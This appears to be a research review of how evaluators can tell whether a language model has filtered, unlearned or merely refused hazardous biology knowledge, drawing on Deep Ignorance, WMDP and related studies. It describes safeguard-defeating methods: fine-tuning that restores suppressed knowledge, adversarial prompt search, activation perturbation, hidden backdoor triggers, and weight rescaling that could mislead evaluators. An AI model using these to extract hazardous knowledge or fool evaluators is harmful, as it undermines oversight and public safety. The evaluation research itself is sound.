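# Judging whether a language model lacks hazardous knowledge with query-only, fine-tuning and weight access

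## What does it mean for a model to lack hazardous knowledge?

Large language models are trained on an enormous body of text, some of which bears on how to build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Developers have several ways to keep a model from passing this material on. A developer that has used one of them may then tell regulators or the public that its model lacks the dangerous knowledge, and outside evaluators, such as government AI safety institutes and independent testing groups, may have to judge whether this is true. How well they can judge depends on whether they may send the model questions, train it further or examine its weights. It also depends on what "lacks the knowledge" means, and papers use the phrase to mean quite different things.

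### How a model stores and shows a fact

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. They hold whatever the model retains from its training text. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token over hundreds of billions of tokens or more. Post-training consists of all the shorter rounds that follow, which turn the predictor into an assistant and teach it, among other things, to decline some requests.

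Given a prompt, each layer of the network computes intermediate numbers called activations. The last layer produces the token probabilities, one for each token that might come next. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, typically in smaller steps. Much of post-training consists of fine-tuning, as do many attacks on a model's safeguards.

### Three models that do not name the year

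Suppose a developer wanted a model that does not tell people that the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded in 1948. The developer could search the training text for pages that give the year, remove them, and train a model from scratch on the rest. The result is a filtered model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for weapons-related biology. They used a keyword filter to discard about 8% of the pretraining documents, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest.

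Retraining from scratch is expensive, so the developer might instead take a model that has already learned the year and train it further until it no longer shows the knowledge, producing an unlearned model. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) did this by pushing the activations on hazardous text towards those of a self-described novice, while a second term in the training objective kept the activations on harmless text near their old values. Later papers test a method from the same work called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning).

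Cheapest of all, the developer can leave the knowledge alone and train the model to decline when someone asks. This is a refusing model.

None of the three models gives the year, and the wording of an answer is weak evidence of which model produced it, because developers can train a model to answer "I don't know" as easily as "I can't help with that". If the filter worked, the filtered model lacks the knowledge, and nothing can bring it out without supplying it. The refusing model has the knowledge and could use it. The unlearned model may have lost the knowledge, or the knowledge may be suppressed, meaning that the weights still store it but ordinary prompts do not bring it out.

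Early evidence suggested that further training tends to suppress abilities rather than remove them. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) taught small networks to count one symbol in a string, then fine-tuned them to count another. The old ability usually survived beneath a thin "wrapper", and deleting a few weights or training briefly on the old task brought it back. The experiments used toy tasks, with a check on a model trained on children's stories, so they suggest a mechanism for large models but do not establish one.

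### Behaviour, content and history

An evaluator may face three different claims about a hazardous fact. The behaviour claim is that the model will not state it, the content claim is that the weights do not hold it, and the history claim is that the developer filtered the relevant text out of the training data. Any of these claims can be true while another is false.

| Case | Behaviour: model does not state the year | Content: weights do not hold it | History: developer filtered the text |
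|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model, filter caught every page | True | True | True |
| The same model, with a page about the WHO pasted into the prompt | False | True | True |
| Filtered model, filter missed some pages | Probably false | False | True |
| Unlearned model with suppressed knowledge | True for ordinary prompts | False | False |
| Refusing model | True for ordinary prompts | False | False |
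| Unfiltered model that never picked the fact up | True | True | False |

The pasted page is a realistic case. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. The last row is also realistic. Their unfiltered model scored only about 50% on a multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25%, so it lacked many of the answers even though its training data had not been filtered.

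Filters can miss pages, and outsiders can seldom tell how good a developer's filter was. By 2025, several leading developers had publicly mentioned filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that gave precise details of what it had removed, how much it had removed, or how it had checked the result.

A model can contain knowledge that its behaviour doesn't show, even when nobody has tried to hide it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) studied three open models in *Inside-Out*, using about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a given book. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and paired every right answer with every wrong one. They defined knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score.

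A score based on token probabilities measured external knowledge, while one based on a simple classifier that reads the model's activations measured internal knowledge. Internal knowledge exceeded external by 40% on average, though the gap varied widely between models (14% for Llama, 57% for Gemma). In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. These percentages can't be assumed to hold for weapons-related subjects, but they show that a model's failure to state something doesn't establish that it lacks the knowledge.

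### When the weights hold nothing

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the content claim an exact form. Take the question whether the WHO dates from 1948 or 1949, and imagine a world in which the right answer is 1949. Every page that gives the year now says 1949, and a developer there trains a model and then unlearns the fact in just the same way. Training involves chance, so the weights will differ from ours somewhat in any case. If unlearning has removed the fact, though, they should not differ in any predictable way because of the year. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after ordinary training, and U the unlearning procedure. U fully removes the fact if and only if

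I(U(θ), Y) = 0.

Here I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the two years are equally likely beforehand, there is one bit to learn. If I is zero, even someone with the weights and unlimited skill and computing power could do no better than toss a coin. In a hypothetical case where some way of reading the weights gave the right year nine times in ten, the mutual information would be at least 1 − h(0.9), about 0.53 bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) is the uncertainty left after a guess that is right with probability p.

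Extracting a fact with any one method proves that the weights held it, but a failed attempt proves little, because the definition covers every possible method. Evaluators also have only one model and cannot observe the counterfactual world, so they must estimate whether the knowledge is present from accuracy over many independent facts. Deeb and Roger do this by retraining a model on some of the removed facts and testing it on the others.

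It also applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. A model that had never read the WHO's founding date could still rule out a million years ago if it knew roughly what the WHO is. Its weights would therefore carry some information about the date, and the mutual information could fall to zero only if the model lost that general knowledge too. General history does not help in choosing between 1948 and 1949, so any information about which is correct must come from having learned it. Restricting the definition to such facts leaves out much of what makes a subject hazardous, such as the skill to work through a procedure or to see why it failed. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test does not cover capabilities such as coding, for which it is hard to find test items where learning some does not help with the others.

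Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, prefer a standard based on the training data. Unlearning is exact when the updated model's weights have the same probability distribution as those of a model trained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. Approximate versions allow a stated distance between the two distributions. They would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that meet this standard and call most current methods suppression, obfuscation, editing or refusal. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) similarly distinguishes removal, which targets the influence of data on the weights, from suppression, which targets outputs.

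The retraining standard in effect requires the model to be as it would have been had the developer filtered the training data, and it can disagree with the mutual-information standard. If a stray page in R gives the year, a model retrained on R may well state it. A model that perfectly imitates the retrained one then passes the retraining standard even though its weights hold the fact. Conversely, a model so damaged that it produces gibberish about the WHO might no longer hold the fact but still fail the retraining standard, because it looks nothing like a retrained model.

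### Which claim matters for which threat

A privacy or copyright dispute may be entirely about the influence of particular documents on the model. For weapons knowledge, the concern is what an attacker can extract, which depends on the kind of access the attacker has.

Customers use most leading models through an API, an interface for sending and receiving text. An attacker using the API sees outputs and perhaps token probabilities, while the developer can screen both prompts and outputs. For these models, the behaviour claim is the one that matters, provided it covers hostile prompts as well as ordinary ones. Deeb and Roger concede that making information hard to reach may be enough for safety. They object that in practice nobody can try every jailbreak (a prompt built to get round a model's safeguards), and that past estimates of robustness to jailbreaks have been too high.

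If customers may also fine-tune the model, the behaviour has to survive training that the developer did not design. A wrapper like the one Jain and colleagues found is weak protection here, and they warn that customers could accidentally remove it while training for something unrelated. So it begins to matter whether the hazardous content is absent from the model, or at least how much training it takes to bring it back.

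Once someone has stolen the weights, or the developer has published them, the developer can no longer control access to the model or recall the copies, so refusal training protects very little. A lack of hazardous knowledge still offers protection, but not permanently, because an attacker with enough text on the subject can try to teach it to the model or put the text in the prompt. The history claim doesn't directly address any of these threats, but a well-documented filter makes it more credible that the weights lack the content.

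Developers can build such claims into a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes the inability argument, in which a developer argues that a model would be too weak to be dangerous even if it were published with every restriction removed. A red team (people who play the attacker) works out how someone could do unacceptable harm with the unrestricted model, then designs proxy tasks that a model would have to be able to do to carry out those plans. The model must fail these tasks even after being fine-tuned to succeed at them. The argument also assumes that such fine-tuning reliably brings out what a model can do, that later changes to the model will not invalidate the result, and that the red team is about as good as real attackers at finding dangerous strategies. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses an inability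 argument in its sketch of an early safety case for a widely deployed system.

A control argument requires less. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), the developer grants that the system could cause serious harm but argues that restrictions prevent it, assuming that nobody will steal the weights. The paper's example of an "intrinsic" argument claims that a system is incapable of serious harm however anyone modifies it, and part of the support offered is that training enforces refusal. This does not support the claim, because refusal is a behaviour that modification can remove.

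### Three kinds of access

With query-only access, also called black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and sees outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as typical of most current third-party evaluations. This access allows test sets, rephrased questions, jailbreaks and heavy repeated sampling. How informative the answers are depends on the model being queried and the safeguards around it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can supply a helpful-only model, a version not trained to refuse, and can switch off the classifiers that screen the traffic.

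Fine-tuning access lets an evaluator choose training examples, have the developer's system train the model on them, and query the result without seeing the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classes fine-tuning as a white-box technique. This report treats it separately because a developer can offer it through an interface while keeping everything else private.

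With weight access, or white-box access, the evaluator can read and change the model's weights and activations. The evaluator can then compute which change to a prompt would most raise the probability of an answer, alter activations midway through the network, train classifiers on activations as Gekhman and colleagues did, and fine-tune the model with any data and settings.

All three concern the finished model. Judging the history claim requires what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, meaning training data, code, documentation and the developer's internal test results. Charnock and colleagues also treat information and time as separate from model access, and combine all of these into graded access levels.

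### WMDP-Bio, the usual stand-in

Researchers cannot publish a test made of real weapons knowledge, so most open experiments use WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the benchmark that Li and colleagues released in 2024. Its four-option multiple-choice questions range from the history of bioterrorism to viral vectors, which laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Academics and consultants wrote questions about knowledge that leads to, is closely related to or forms part of the dangerous material, and experts removed whatever they judged sensitive.

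The benchmark measures hazardous knowledge only indirectly. Its questions cover facts near the hazardous ones rather than the hazardous facts themselves, and recalling facts is only part of what an attacker would need. Li and colleagues say that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the knowledge into the steps that lead to a weapon. They also tested two models on 122 questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions track more dangerous ones, at least for the single unlearning method they tried.

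A model can also beat the 25% expected from random guessing without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46%. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a second version of 1,076 questions that hides the options and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer.

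A model can also score low and still have the knowledge. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score likely lacks it. Their unlearning method lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 65.5% to 29.3%. To check for knowledge that the outputs didn't reveal, they also trained simple classifiers on the model's activations. The classifiers did little better than chance, so Li and colleagues concluded that the method had done more than mask the information. Deeb and Roger later took the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that the benchmark's makers had released, fine-tuned it on some of the questions, and recovered most of the lost accuracy on the others.

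## What do the same tests show on models whose training is known?

When a test gets no facts out of a model, the facts may be gone or the test may have been too weak. One way to judge such a result is to run the same test on a model that was never trained on the subject. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) call a model trained from scratch without the subject the ideal ground truth, but they consider it too expensive and test models on invented authors instead.

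The Deep Ignorance models come close to that ideal for weapons-related biology. O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered data and applied unlearning to some of them. They then compared the models on tests ranging from asking plain questions to altering the models' activations.

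### The models

All the models have the same size, architecture and training settings. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of English web pages, then on 50 billion tokens in a final stage called annealing, which mixed more web pages with scientific papers, Wikipedia and examples of following instructions. The filtered models repeated a little of their remaining text so that every model saw the same number of tokens. Since only the text differed, the researchers can attribute differences in the models' knowledge to the filter. One training run took about five days on 128 high-end GPUs, and the contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000.

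To build the filter, the researchers had a language model extract technical terms from papers that the makers of WMDP-Bio had labelled as close to the hazardous material. The final list had 6,178 terms. The "strong" filter discarded every document containing two or more of them, which removed 9.36% of the annealing documents. The "weak" filter handled pretraining text the same way but passed the flagged annealing documents to a small classifier, which cleared about half of them. In a test on held-out labelled documents, the term list caught about 98% of those on the subject. Some relevant text will therefore have got through, so although we know how these models were trained, it is only very likely that their weights lack the knowledge.

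For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. They attached small sets of extra weights (LoRA adapters) at six layers and trained them to keep the model's activations unchanged on harmless text and to make them orthogonal to the original activations on hazardous text, so that later layers could not use them. A variant adds latent adversarial training, in which an adversary perturbs the activations to draw out the unwanted answers while the model is trained to withhold them. The two versions performed similarly. Both are unlearned models, because the underlying model had learned the biology before the researchers trained it not to show that knowledge.

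### What a multiple-choice score measures

The unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the original WMDP-Bio questions, and the strong-filter model scored 39.9%. An evaluator who saw only the second figure, well above the 25% expected from guessing, would think the filter had missed a lot of hazardous material.

Much of the excess comes from shortcuts in the questions. The three models that saw only the answer options were right 50% to 55% of the time, and all three correctly answered the same 405 questions, almost a third of the test. The strong-filter model scored 49.1% on those 405 questions and 34.7% on the other 868, known as the robust set. The unfiltered model scored 73.3% on the 405 and 43.2% on the robust set.

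On the 1,076-question cloze version, which hides the answer options, the strong-filter model scored 24.4%, no better than guessing, and the unfiltered model scored 36.3%. A score on that many questions has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the 11.9-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

Hiding the options makes the test harder for every model, though. The score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a stronger open model of similar size, fell from 72.4% on the original questions to 46.3%. A model like the unfiltered one scores only about 11 points higher than a model that knows nothing, so an evaluator with no reference model would have trouble interpreting a score of, say, 30%.

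A model can also score low because it is unfamiliar with exam questions, which a filter might have removed along with the biology. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and a weak-filter model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents that had passed the term list. Both gained about 2 points on the robust set, and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points. General damage from filtering does not explain the gap either. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the weak-filter model 44.8% and the strong-filter model 43.2%.

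### Direct questions and hostile prompts

Filtered and circuit-broken models both scored well below the unfiltered model when asked directly. The circuit-broken models scored slightly lower than the filtered models on multiple choice and slightly higher on the cloze test.

The researchers then tried two prompt attacks. In the first, they put sixteen solved questions before each new one, and the filtered models scored higher than the circuit-broken ones but lower than the unfiltered model. The second attack, GCG-U, automatically searches for a string of text that works across many questions. The filtered models revealed less on average under this attack.

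From these results alone, an evaluator could report that both kinds of model fail to show the knowledge, but could not say why. Ranking them by multiple-choice score would have put them in the wrong order, because the circuit-broken model, which was trained on all the biology text, scored lower than the model trained on almost none of it.

### Questions with the answer in the prompt

Another test that needs only queries does separate the two. It uses the 1,000 questions based on paper abstracts. O'Brien and colleagues instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial language model, to write these so that a lay reader would find them trivial with the abstract and hard without it. The researchers then asked each question without the abstract ("closed-book") and with it ("open-book").

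In a summary of the study, O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered model scored nearly at chance in the closed-book form and close to the unfiltered model in the open-book form. They suggest the small remaining gap arises because the unfiltered model can combine the supplied text with knowledge from its training. The circuit-broken models did much worse in the open-book form, even though the supplied text contained the answer.

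The difference arises because data filtering leaves a model able to read, whereas circuit breaking disrupts the processing of any text on the hazardous subject, including text in the prompt. So if a model reads passages on other subjects well but can't find an answer in a passage on the hazardous one, an evaluator has good reason to think the developer modified it after pretraining. Refusal training or an outside filter on the traffic could produce the same failure, so the evaluator would want to test a helpful-only version with the filters switched off.

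Failing the open-book test is much stronger evidence about what the developer did than about what the weights hold. When O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to filtered models, those models also failed the test, although they contained little hazardous knowledge to suppress. Passing the test doesn't establish that the developer filtered the data, either. A filtered model should fail closed-book and pass open-book, but so would an unlearned model whose training had blocked recall without impairing reading. The study didn't test any unlearning method of that kind.

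### Fine-tuning on unrelated text

An evaluator with fine-tuning access can try to undo suppression without supplying any hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their scores on the biology questions, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

This comes close to proving that the circuit-broken models still had the knowledge in their weights. The filtered models trained on the same Wikipedia articles and gained nothing, so the circuit-broken models can't have learned the answers from the biology in those articles. An evaluator with only one model to test lacks this control and would have to run the same training on a reference model. The Deep Ignorance models are public and could serve as the reference, at least for this subject and for models of roughly this size.

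A score that stays the same after training on unrelated text is harder to interpret, because some unlearned models also show no recovery. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) applied several attacks to models unlearned by steering their activations. Fine-tuning on WikiText did not bring the knowledge back, but other changes to the weights restored much of it, often to nearly the original level. An evaluator who ran only the WikiText test could have mistaken these models for filtered ones.

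### Fine-tuning on the subject

O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on the labelled biology papers themselves, going through all 24,453 twice. This took about 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the original training text. They did four runs, two adjusting all the weights and two adjusting only LoRA adapters. Each run took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which is well within the means of a government institute. By their count, this fine-tuning was longer than any comparable attack in earlier papers that reported their settings.

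The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little of this training. The filtered models improved more slowly and were still noticeably below the unfiltered model at the end.

The papers included those that the test's makers had used to write the questions, so training on them supplied the answers. The filtered models' scores rose, but this doesn't show that the models had the knowledge beforehand. The models differed in how quickly their scores rose, but speed is hard to interpret because it also depends on related knowledge and on how the weights are arranged. An evaluator with only one model would have had no unfiltered model to compare its rising score with.

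### Altered activations

With access to the weights, the researchers could also alter the model's activations as it ran, without changing the weights themselves. They computed changes to the activations at five layers, intended to make the model answer 32 practice questions correctly, and then applied the same changes while it answered the test questions.

The disturbances raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores so much that O'Brien and colleagues called the attack "surprisingly effective", but the same kind of attack failed on the cloze test. If the disturbances had uncovered hidden knowledge of biology, scores should have risen on both tests. The researchers suspect that the models instead picked up general tricks for choosing among visible options. An evaluator with full weight access who used only multiple-choice questions could have accused the developer of hiding knowledge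 that the model never had.

In another experiment, the researchers had Claude rewrite the biology papers so that the advanced content was wrong, then mixed the result into the annealing text of filtered models. They expected the false facts to make the models harder to retrain, but training on them often raised scores on the biology tests instead. They guess that biology-style text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. An evaluator would therefore need to check a recovered score against questions on which shortcuts don't work before treating it as recovered knowledge.

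The table sets out the results for circuit breaking and for filtering on its own, with the unfiltered model as the yardstick.

| Test | Access needed | Circuit-broken models | Filtered models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions, options visible | Queries | Well below the unfiltered model, and slightly below the filtered ones | About 34–35%, against 43% for the unfiltered model |
| Direct questions, options hidden | Queries with token probabilities | Slightly above the filtered models | About 24–27%, against 36% for the unfiltered model |
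| Sixteen solved questions in the prompt | Queries | Lower than the filtered models | Below the unfiltered model |
| Abstract with the answer in the prompt | Queries | Fail | Almost match the unfiltered model |
| Fine-tuning on WikiText | Fine-tuning | Knowledge returns quickly | No change |
| Fine-tuning on biology papers | Fine-tuning | Reach the unfiltered level after little training | Rise slowly and end below the unfiltered level |
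| Altered activations, options visible | Weights | Most resistant with latent adversarial training | Scores rise markedly |
| Altered activations, options hidden | Weights | Less resistant than the filtered models | Scores stay low |

### Models with both defences

A developer can both filter the training data and apply unlearning, and several of the released models were made this way. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to the sixteen-example prompt and to altered activations, but made little difference on most other tests. The researchers suggest only that it might also have slightly slowed fine-tuning on the subject.

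Combining filtering with circuit breaking makes the evaluator's job harder. Such a model lacks the knowledge, but an evaluator who saw it fail the open-book test and correctly inferred that the developer used circuit breaking could easily conclude that the knowledge was still there, as it was in the circuit-broken model without filtering. To find out, the evaluator would have to remove the circuit breaking by fine-tuning and see whether any knowledge appeared.

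An attack that combined fine-tuning on the biology papers with putting the relevant abstract in the prompt succeeded on all the models, including those with both defences. This attack cannot show whether the original weights contained the knowledge, because the fine-tuning and the prompt both supply it. For an attacker who has the papers and access to the weights, the result matters much more than whether the original model's training data was filtered.

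### Later work

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) builds on the finding that filtering resists fine-tuning, and cites the filtered Deep Ignorance model as ten times more robust than the best post-training safeguards. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of English. Removing viral proteins from the training data made models with 35 million to 3 billion weights worse at predicting viral proteins but not other proteins, and larger models tended to be affected more. This supports the claim that filtering works selectively, but not the specific tests used on the Deep Ignorance models. Filtering held up much less well in *DETER* (2026), where a filtered model with about a billion weights caught up with its unfiltered counterpart after training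 on about 100,000 tokens of medical text. However, the paper measured how well the models predicted such text, not how well they answered questions.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They rescaled some weights in the released unfiltered and strong-filter models without changing what either model does. In the attention parts of the network, the model multiplies numbers called queries by numbers called keys. Multiplying all the query weights by 8 and dividing all the key weights by 8 leaves every product, and therefore every answer, unchanged. But the effect of each small training step depends on the size of the weights, so the rescaled model learns at a different speed.

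Rosati and colleagues then trained each version on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps and tested it on 100 others. They repeated each run three times and checked accuracy every 25 steps.

| Model | Query weights multiplied by | Median steps to 60% on the training questions | Final accuracy on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 (unchanged) | 125 | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 42.7% |
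| Strong filter | 1 (unchanged) | 150 | 45.3% |
| Strong filter | 8 | 125 | 54.0% |

With the weights as released, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one, as in the original study. Rescaling the weights removed most of that difference, and slowing the unfiltered model made it look more resistant than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the reported resistance is an artefact of how the weights are scaled.

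Rosati and colleagues' experiment does not support so strong a claim. They trained only briefly on test questions, while O'Brien and colleagues trained for thousands of steps on scientific papers. The questions were multiple-choice with visible options, so some of the gains may come from shortcuts. The experiment also compared a sped-up filtered model with an unfiltered model at its original scale. Rosati and colleagues did not test the unfiltered model with its query weights multiplied by 8, so nobody knows whether it would have pulled ahead again.

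Two models can give identical answers to every query and still relearn at quite different speeds. A developer could slow relearning in a model full of hazardous knowledge by rescaling its weights in a single pass, and an evaluator with only a fine-tuning API would have no direct way to detect the change. Rescaling doesn't affect the open-book test, which depends only on the model's answers.

### How far the results carry

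The filtered models scored similarly. The researchers tried all four combinations of strong and weak filtering across the two training stages, and scores ranged from 34.0% to 36.8% on the robust set and from 24.4% to 26.8% on the cloze test. An evaluator who knew from other evidence that a developer had filtered its data could not have determined from these scores how strict the filtering was.

None of the models in the study refuse requests, because O'Brien and colleagues did not train them to follow instructions in conversation. Evaluators of commercial models will have to distinguish refusal from ignorance and suppression, and these experiments can't show how well the tests would separate all three.

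The models also knew little biology to begin with. The researchers stopped once the unfiltered model had passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio questions, whereas comparable open models scored between 61% and 72%. Larger, more capable models may work out some missing facts from the related science that a filter leaves in. If so, they could do well on questions about text they never read, and a good score would be weaker evidence that the developer had not filtered the training data.

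The contrast between filtering and unlearning may hold only for factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used similar attacks to test whether two conversational models with 1.7 billion weights would comply with harmful requests. Other researchers had trained one of the models on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning, and a prompt full of examples succeeded against it more often than against the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues' explanation is that a precise scientific answer requires facts found in a small share of the training text, while compliance is a general tendency that a model can learn from almost any of that text. A developer's report of having filtered out harmful text therefore gives an evaluator little reason to expect the model to resist harmful requests.

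## What can answers to queries show?

O'Brien and colleagues knew the training history of every model they tested. An evaluator of a commercial model usually has a single model, doesn't know its training history, and may only be able to send it questions and read its answers.

### Why a right answer proves more than a wrong one

If a model states a fact that it could not have guessed or found in the prompt, it knew the fact. Failing to state the fact is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether an evaluator has got the best out of a model, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. On one benchmark of software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws of a common type. When another team ran the same model inside different software, it exploited 71% of them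 at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls it a commonplace that tests set only a lower bound on a model's capability.

How much a right answer proves depends on how hard it is to guess. One right answer to a four-option question shows almost nothing. Repeated attempts make a lucky guess more likely, but evaluators have good reason to use them. Many tests of unlearning take the most probable token at each step ("greedy decoding"), which yields one fixed answer per question, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that such tests falsely indicate successful unlearning.

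*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) samples k answers to each question and scores the most revealing one. If a model gives the right answer with probability p each time, at least one of k answers is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An answer that comes up only 2% of the time therefore has a 73% chance of appearing in 64 attempts. Leakage rose sharply with k for almost every unlearning method tested. Under greedy decoding, an answer can stay hidden just because its first token isn't the most likely one. Once sampling produces that token, the model often completes the answer with high confidence.

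One of their questions asks for the new number of the 666 bus to Hel, in Poland. Three unlearned models each produced the answer, 669, within 64 attempts, but so did a model retrained without the article that gives the number. A model choosing at random among the twenty nearest numbers would produce 669 within 64 attempts about 96% of the time. An evaluator who counts the best of many attempts has to give the same number of attempts to a model that can't know the answer, or else ask for something too long to guess.

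Developers can also train a model to pass this test. Reisizadeh and colleagues built an unlearning method that kept leakage close to zero over 128 attempts on a benchmark of invented authors. This is evidence about what the model will say, but the answers could still be in its weights.

### How much a failure rules out

Suppose a model scores 25% on the 868 biology questions left after O'Brien and colleagues removed those with obvious shortcuts. A model that guessed every time would also average 25%, with a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 868), or about 1.5 percentage points. In 95% of tests, the guessing model's score would fall between roughly 22% and 28%.

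A model that knows 4% of the answers, about 35 facts, and guesses the rest has an expected score of 28%, so it would score within the guesser's range about half the time. A model that scores at chance could therefore still know a few dozen of the facts, and the average doesn't show which ones.

A baseline of 25% is also not always right, since the strong-filter model scored about 35% on these same questions. If an evaluator instead compares the score with a reference model's, both scores have sampling error. Treating them as independent gives the difference a standard error of about 2.3 points, so a gap of less than about 4.5 points could easily be due to chance.

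Guessing matters less for open-ended questions and jailbreaks, and evaluators more often report that no attempt succeeded. If prompts of some kind succeed at rate p, the chance of seeing no success in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so 300 failures give a 95% upper bound of about 1% on p. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the general rule that an evaluator needs about ln(1/η)/ε trials to catch a behaviour of frequency ε with probability 1 − η, so lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

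The bound covers only prompts drawn the same way as the evaluator's. Results from 300 English prompts written by one red team don't bound the success rate of prompts in another language, and attackers search for prompts that work rather than drawing them at random. Sampling one prompt 300 times bounds only that prompt's success rate.

Srivastava also analyses a harder case, in which a model behaves exactly like a safe one except on rare trigger inputs. If the triggers are scattered at random, choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help. The chance of finding a trigger in m queries is at most mε, where ε is the fraction of inputs that are triggers. With one trigger per ten million inputs, 10,000 queries have at most a 0.1% chance of finding one. This is a worst case, and a real model with a hidden trigger might also differ from a safe one on other inputs.

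### What each form of query access rules out

When a commercial product doesn't give a hazardous fact, the model may not know it, or a classifier, refusal training or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) may have kept it out of the answer. Casper and colleagues point out that an evaluator who sees only the product's inputs and outputs can't study its filters separately from the model. Charnock and colleagues add that query limits may prevent evaluators from collecting enough answers for a statistically significant result.

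Once testers switch off the classifiers and remove the system prompt, any failure must come from the model itself. Testing a helpful-only version also removes refusal as a cause. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a definition by which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and a helpful-only version is meant to try. If it answers well where the original model failed, the original had the knowledge and was refusing to give it.

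Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can let the evaluator read this chain of thought in full. According to Charnock and colleagues, it can help distinguish refusals and apparent underperformance from a model's real limits. If the reasoning gives 1948 as the year the WHO was founded but the final answer is "I don't know", the evaluator has proof that the model knew. A model may still know the year when its reasoning never mentions it, because it need not write down everything it has stored.

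Token probabilities help with answers too rare to turn up in sampling. It would take about 300,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an answer with a probability of one in 100,000, but an evaluator who can read the token probabilities can calculate that figure directly. The figure is informative only when compared with the probabilities of similar wrong answers. If the correct answer is 1948 and a model gives it no more probability than 1947 or 1949, the model lacks knowledge of the year. But if the model gives the right year ten times the probability of its neighbours across many questions, its weights contain information about the answers, even though it may never output them.

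Casper and colleagues class token probabilities as grey-box access, a step beyond queries alone, and so do Charnock and colleagues. Developers have a commercial reason to withhold these probabilities, because they can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. Charnock and colleagues count helpful-only versions, switched-off classifiers and raw chains of thought as black-box access, so two evaluators who both report "black-box" testing may have had very different access.

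### Why a helpful-only version can't separate filtering from unlearning

The helpful-only version of a filtered model gives wrong answers because it never learned the facts. The helpful-only version of an unlearned model may also give wrong answers, because the unlearning is still in place. The table gives an example in which an evaluator starts with no idea which of three kinds of model a developer has built, tests the helpful-only version and gets a chance-level score. All the starting beliefs and probabilities are invented.

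| Kind of model | Belief before the test | Probability of a chance-level score | Belief after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 33.3% | 0.95 | 51.1% |
| Unlearned | 33.3% | 0.90 | 48.4% |
| Refusing | 33.3% | 0.01 | 0.5% |

The last column is each starting belief multiplied by the probability beside it, then rescaled so that the results add up to 100%. How far the evaluator's beliefs shift between two kinds of model depends on the ratio of their probabilities, called the likelihood ratio. For a filtered model against a refusing one, the ratio is 95, which almost rules out the refusing model. For a filtered model against an unlearned one, it is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so the evaluator learns almost nothing about which of the two it is.

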